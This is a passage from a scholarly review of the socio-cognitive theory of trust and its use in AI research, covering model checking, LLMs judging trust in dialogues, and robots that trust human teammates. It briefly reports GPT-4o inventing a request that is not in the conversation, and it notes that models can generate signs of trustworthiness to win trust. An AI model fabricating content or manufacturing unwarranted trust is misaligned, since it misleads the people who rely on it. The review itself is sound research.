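The second figure applies if she thinks that he may intend to hurry. Here a fully probabilistic theory keeps ability and willingness apart.

Huang and Kwiatkowska proved that the general checking problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This is true even for questions about a single agent's beliefs. They then identified three restricted versions that a computer can always solve:

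| What the program checks | Cost as the problem grows |
|---|---|
| Events within a limited number of steps | At most exponential time |
| Events over unlimited time, but only one agent's beliefs and trust, with no beliefs about beliefs | Moderate growth in memory, possibly exponential time |
| Certain questions about whether the trustor will become completely sure | Polynomial time, so often practical |

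The version that takes the least computation covers only trust with probability 1, so it could not handle the homeowner who trusts her builder to degree 0.66. These results make the objection about computational demands precise, but they concern analysing a whole system in advance, which an agent choosing a partner need not do.

The objection about motives remains, because the checker needs the probability the trustor assigns to each of the trustee's goals and intentions. Huang and Kwiatkowska expect experience, personal preferences and social norms to inform these probabilities, but their method takes the probabilities as given. They left building a working tool to future research.

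### Language models as a source of beliefs

In conversation, people often reveal what they can do and what they want, but earlier trust programs could hardly use this information. Debnath and colleagues tested whether large language models could infer trust from conversations. They wrote five between a fictional professor and Alex, a student who hopes to do a PhD with him. Alex starts well, then misses deadlines without asking for help, and finally decides to work in industry.

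The researchers gave four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2) a description of trust drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. It covered willingness, competence and "safety", the assurance that the other person poses no harm. For each conversation, the researchers asked the models to state both people's goals, assess the trust between them and suggest how to improve it. For two of the conversations, the researchers published scores from 0 to 3 for how closely the models' answers matched the first author's.

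GPT-4o did best on the opening conversation, with full marks for everything except willingness, where it scored 2, but it invented a request from the professor for a clear methodological approach. In the conversation about missed deadlines, Llama scored only 1 for willingness and 1 for competence but 3 for the overall level of trust, while Mixtral scored 3 for willingness and 1 for the overall level. The overall scores alone therefore did not show how well a model had judged the components, since it could reach the expected verdict after judging them poorly, or get one right and still misjudge the overall level.

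The study shows that language models can produce plausible accounts of the component beliefs without hand-written rules, but not that these accounts are accurate. One person supplied all the reference answers, and the characters had no real intentions or later behaviour to check the accounts against. The models also answered in words such as "moderately strong", which an agent would have to convert into numbers to use the formula. More recent models would probably score higher on the same test, but that would not remove these limits.

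In a second exercise, the models played a professor trying to win a student's trust and planned messages to convey willingness, competence and safety. This makes conversation harder to use as evidence, because a program that can recognise the signs of trustworthiness can also produce them.

### Asking people directly

When the trustor is a person, a researcher can use a questionnaire to ask what she believes. To measure trust as the socio-cognitive model describes it, the questionnaire would need separate questions about the trustee's ability, the trustee's willingness, the outside conditions and the trustor's own goal. It would also need to measure probability and confidence separately, since a "degree of credibility" combines them.

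To validate such a questionnaire, researchers would need to show not only that people can fill it in, but also that their answers stay stable while their opinions do and predict whether they delegate. Respondents should also rate a person's ability and willingness differently when the two actually differ. A homeowner who likes her builder may give him high marks for everything, in which case the questionnaire measures only her general attitude towards him.

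Turning the answers into a degree of trust is also difficult because the result can depend on how the ratings are scaled. Suppose a homeowner rates two builders from 1 to 10. Builder A gets 8 for ability and 2 for willingness, and builder B gets 5 and 3. If the researcher divides each rating by ten and multiplies, A wins by 0.16 to 0.15. If the researcher instead rescales the ratings so that the lowest possible is 0 and the highest is 1, B wins by 0.10 to 0.09, although the homeowner's opinions have not changed. The weakest-belief rule puts B first either way because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Multiplying is justified only if the sizes of the numbers are meaningful, which an ordinary rating scale does not guarantee.

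## Use in research on automation, explainable AI and robots

A homeowner can form beliefs about a builder's intentions, but a program or a robot may not have any. Some philosophers object that people can rely on such machines but cannot trust them. If they are right, a theory of trust is of little use to researchers on automation, except where the machine has to trust somebody.

### Trust or mere reliance?

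Castelfranchi and Falcone require a mind only of the trustor, so the homeowner can trust her electric drill as well as her builder.

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. The paper compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, the trustor predicts whether the trustee will perform and does not care why. On the affective account she also expects goodwill, and on the normative account she expects the trustee to do what it ought to do. An AI system can meet the conditions that all three share, since a user can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But it has no goodwill and bears no responsibility, so it cannot betray anyone. Only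 the rational account therefore fits AI, and in Ryan's view that account describes reliance.

*The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It describes people who "trust" ChatGPT as being used to a product that seldom fails and has no obligation to them in return.

The socio-cognitive model doesn't fit neatly into Ryan's scheme. In the model, trust in a builder includes beliefs about his motives, so the account isn't purely predictive, but trust in a drill requires only the belief that it will work. Ryan and Castelfranchi could agree on everything the homeowner believes about her drill and still disagree about whether to call it trust, so their dispute is partly about the meaning of the word.

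Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy diverts attention from the responsibility of the people who develop and use it. The model offers a way to avoid this, because it allows a passenger in a self-driving car to have two trustees. She trusts the car to drive, which requires competence, and she trusts the manufacturer to test and repair it, which requires both competence and willingness. Researchers who ask passengers only whether they trust the car miss this distinction.

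In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante (2010) uses Castelfranchi and Falcone's model to defend trust in software agents. He starts with the example of a concert producer, who can sign a contract that compensates her if the band cancels, or have the musicians mime to a recording to prevent a bad performance. If she wants a great live show, she has to trust them. He thinks cooperation among programs also needs this kind of trust, because contracts and technical safeguards do not cover everything.

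Durante finds the model fairly compatible with features that computer scientists attribute to autonomous agents, such as persistence, reactivity and truthfulness. A trustor could give each feature three numbers between 0 and 1: how probable it is, how much it matters for the goal, and how easily she can check it. The last number is a useful addition, since an intention is much harder to check than a skill. He did not build or test a program that uses these numbers.

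Durante has more trouble with predictability. He quotes the computer ethicists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who want artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They point out that a program able to rewrite itself may change several times during one slow exchange with a person, so the person's past experience of it becomes a poor guide to its behaviour. Durante replies that a fully predictable agent would leave no risk, and so no room for trust. He adds that predictability depends on the observer, because a programmer who reads the code sees fixed rules where a user sees choices. This is a fair answer to the claim that only people can be trusted, but it gives no reason to want less predictable machines, so Grodzinsky and colleagues could accept it without changing their advice.

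Critics also object that a program cannot repent of a failure or fear punishment. Durante suggests that, instead, a third party can record the failure publicly, and the program can eventually be barred from further work if its success rate falls. Both measures would protect other users. But unlike a repentant builder, who tries to do better next time, a program with a bad record changes only if somebody has designed it to respond.

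### Trust between programs without minds

Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, avoids the question of motives by studying trust between programs that have no mental states or feelings. Each program calculates a potential trustee's success rate at similar tasks and compares it with a threshold above the average performance in the system. A program without a record is not trusted. Taddeo compares two programs without records to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who have to deal with each other before either has grounds for trust. A record can also come from dealings with others, as in a reputation system.

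Taddeo measures trust by what it saves. A buyer who trusts a seller spends less time and energy on searching and supervision, and Taddeo expresses the relation as an equation:

level of trust = (1 − 2 × resources used)³

Trust is 1 when the trustor uses no resources on supervision, 0 when it uses half of them, and −1, complete distrust, when it uses all of them. The designer can replace the cube with a higher odd power for a friendlier environment. At a quarter of the resources, the cube gives 0.125 and the fifth power gives 0.03, so the same supervision indicates less trust where there is less to fear. That is sensible, but at three quarters of the resources the result rises from −0.125 to −0.03, so heavy supervision indicates less distrust in a safe environment than in a dangerous one.

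The equation also treats low supervision as trust, whatever the reason. A homeowner who never visits the site because she is ill would count as highly trusting. Castelfranchi and Falcone avoid this mistake by separating the attitude from the act.

Taddeo cites Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 paper but classes it, with Gambetta's work, as a probabilistic evaluation of trustworthiness, the view they wrote their 2000 paper to oppose. Taddeo also objects that such accounts consider only the trustor's beliefs and neglect the effects of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone's book answers part of this objection, since it covers the act of trusting and the relation that follows.

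Another of Taddeo's arguments does not apply to the socio-cognitive model. Taddeo argues that if trust were simply a relation between buyer and seller, anyone who trusted an eBay seller would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut. Taddeo therefore makes trust a property of the purchase. In the socio-cognitive model, the trustor trusts someone for a particular action and goal, so trusting a seller does not imply trusting that seller's legal advice.

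### The frameworks that automation researchers cite

Most studies of automation put a person in the trustor's place, and many of them start from theories other than Falcone's. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about organisations, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not the trustor can monitor that party. They divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, adapt this kind of analysis to machines. Their bases of trust are what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose).

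Ability and performance correspond closely to the competence belief. The other terms divide up willingness differently. The homeowner may believe that her builder is fond of her (benevolence) and keeps his promises (integrity), and still doubt that he intends to build this wall, because he has three other jobs. The socio-cognitive model directly includes a belief about his intention. Lee and See's "purpose" avoids Ryan's objection, because a machine can have a purpose without having intentions. Their terms are also closer to things that a designer can change or display, which is useful if the designer wants operators to rely on an autopilot only when it works well.

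Researchers still cite Lee and See, for example in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), a framework for managing trust while people and AI work together, and in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026). *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, cites Mayer and colleagues. Huang and Kwiatkowska cite both works. These citations show that researchers know the works, but not that the theories shaped their studies.

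The socio-cognitive model has been used mostly in multi-agent systems, and even there cognitive models are a minority. In a review, Pinyol and Sabater-Mir classified 25 trust and reputation models as numerical or cognitive. Only four were even partly cognitive: Castelfranchi and Falcone's own, its refinement in formal logic, and two that Pinyol, Sabater-Mir or both had helped to develop. The review also bases its definition of a trust model on Castelfranchi's idea that trusting implies a decision to rely on someone.

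Colleagues also honoured Falcone with a volume of essays. One contribution, *Essay in honor of Rino Falcone* (2025), is about trust in cognitive architectures, which are general computer models of how a mind works. The volume shows that other researchers respect his work, but it is weaker evidence of use than a study whose researchers chose his model over its rivals because they needed it.

### An AI that has to trust people

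A group at Delft University of Technology has used the model more directly by making the machine the trustor. This avoids the dispute about reliance, because the human trustee certainly has intentions. The group calls the machine's assessment "artificial trust" and acknowledges that it differs from human trust.

In *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams*, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), at Delft, built a conceptual model from the competence and willingness beliefs. It also uses the hidden qualities (krypta) and visible signs (manifesta) from the experiment with simulated doctors. For the hidden qualities, they used ability, benevolence and integrity, from Mayer and colleagues. They link ability to competence, and all three to willingness. Because ability affects both beliefs, the two are not independent, whereas the 2000 formula assumes they are.

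*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) reports an experiment to find visible signs of these qualities. In it, 54 people worked with simple artificial agents to collect products in a supermarket simulated as a two-dimensional grid. The literature suggested that an agent could look for ability in speed and accuracy, benevolence in help given to a teammate, and integrity in kept commitments. The researchers logged each participant's behaviour and compared it with the participant's own report of how trustworthy they had been.

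Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity were related to trustworthiness, but the participants' strategy and how they weighed benefits against drawbacks mattered more. For example, someone with a good memory may find it easy to fetch a product that another player would rather leave. This supports basing trust on a belief about a person's willingness to do the particular task rather than on a general judgment of character, because a kind and honest teammate may still skip a job that takes too much effort.

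Centeio Jorge and colleagues recognise that their comparison had no independent measure of trustworthiness and that people do not always judge themselves accurately. The experiment can therefore show which signs go together with self-reports and success, but not whether an agent that used those signs would choose its helpers well.

### Explaining trust and changing it

Centeio Jorge and colleagues introduce an experiment on explanation with the example of an artificial co-pilot that judges the human pilot unable to fly safely in fog and calls for help, although the pilot disagrees. If the co-pilot stores only a low score for the pilot, it can report only that score. Storing a belief about the pilot's competence in fog lets it give that belief as its reason, and the pilot can then respond, perhaps by pointing to recent training. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also warn that people may not welcome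 being told that a machine distrusts them.

For that experiment, reported in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) put 120 people into a simulated rescue mission with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each participant had ten minutes to search ten areas and bring six victims to safety. Moving critically injured victims or large rocks required both teammates, only the robot could remove trees, and either could handle the remaining obstacles. The two exchanged messages in a chat window, where the participant chose from set phrases.

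Like Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, RescueBot's trust model separates competence from willingness and keeps separate beliefs for each kind of task: searching, clearing obstacles and rescuing. All beliefs start at 0, and the robot raises or lowers them by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 according to what the participant does. It also adjusts willingness for an assumed preference for easier tasks. It then adds the competence and willingness beliefs to get a trust level between −1 and 1.

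Because the robot adds skill and willingness together, skill can make up for reluctance, as it could in the fuzzy map that Falcone's group used. But the robot also keeps the two values separately, so it can still tell a skilled but reluctant participant that it doubts their commitment.

The accuracy of such an explanation depends on the rule that updates the beliefs. If a participant lies about where a critically injured victim is, RescueBot subtracts 0.4 each from willingness and competence. One lie can therefore lower a new teammate's combined score from 0 to −0.8, before any adjustment for preferences. A lie is good evidence that somebody is unwilling to cooperate but poor evidence that they cannot search a room, so a robot that gave incompetence as its reason would be misleading them.

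RescueBot also improves on the 2000 formula by keeping a separate confidence value, which rises when its observations agree. It trusts a teammate only if both the trust level and the confidence pass their thresholds.

The researchers compared five ways of communicating the robot's trust with a version that did not communicate it, with an average of 20 participants per condition. The methods differed in whether the robot used text or graphics, gave explanations, and reported continuously or occasionally. Every version with explanations increased people's trust in the robot and their satisfaction, but a graphical display of the trust level without explanations did not.

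Here researchers outside Falcone's group used the theory in a working agent. The result supports the idea that reasons are more useful to a teammate than a score. But no version of the robot gave a plain success rate as its explanation ("you completed two of your last five rescues"), and that might have worked as well as explanations based on competence and willingness. Also, people can trust the robot more without having better grounds for doing so.

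A system can also explain itself to the person who has to trust it, and researchers can use the model to decide what to measure. Suppose the homeowner uses a program to estimate how many bricks she needs. If it shows its arithmetic, she can revise her belief about its competence. If it discloses that a brick company pays the people behind it for every sale, she learns something about their motives. If it warns that her drawings leave out the gate, she learns about the conditions it is working under. The arithmetic might raise her trust while the disclosure lowers it, and a single question about overall trust could then show no change.

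Other accounts of when people should trust AI contain similar ideas. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), which *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* cites, makes justified trust depend on "competence and alignment". Alignment has much the same function as willingness, but a system can be aligned with its user's interests without intending anything. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, cite this work alongside a formalisation from the Delft group.

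Warranted trust is close to what Castelfranchi and Falcone call rational trust, but trust can be rational without being warranted. If a user reads a careful safety report that happens to be wrong, her trust is rational because she has good evidence, but the system does not deserve her trust. The resemblance does not prove influence, since anyone who asks when trust is justified is likely to consider evidence and competence.

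### Robots and open delegation

Cantucci and Falcone have themselves applied the theory to social robotics, in experiments with robots that adjust how much help they give. Deciding how much help to give is a problem from the theory of delegation. Suppose the homeowner asks a robot for 50 bricks, and the robot calculates that the wall needs 60. It could bring 50, bring 60, or ask her what she wants. To choose well, it needs beliefs about her goal as well as her instruction. She has to trust its judgment, which is a separate competence from its ability to carry bricks.

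An "open" delegation lets the trustee make its own choices and plans. Castelfranchi and Falcone warned in their 2000 paper that an over-confident trustor may grant this freedom to a trustee that cannot use it well. The trustor can narrow the delegation instead of taking the task away. For example, if a robot carries bricks reliably but calculates badly, a homeowner can still have it carry the bricks but set the number of bricks herself.

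*Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, by Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, considers machines that use their trust in people to allocate tasks. The outcome of such a decision, and the way the machine communicates it, can affect the person's trust in the machine. This gives designers a reason to consider Falcone and Castelfranchi's earlier observation that relying on someone can change how they behave. If a robot takes a job away from a hesitant teammate, that person may become less willing to do the next one, which would appear to confirm the robot's low trust in them. The paper was a collaboration between the Delft group and researchers at the University of Michigan and the US Air Force Academy, so interest in artificial trust has spread beyond one laboratory.
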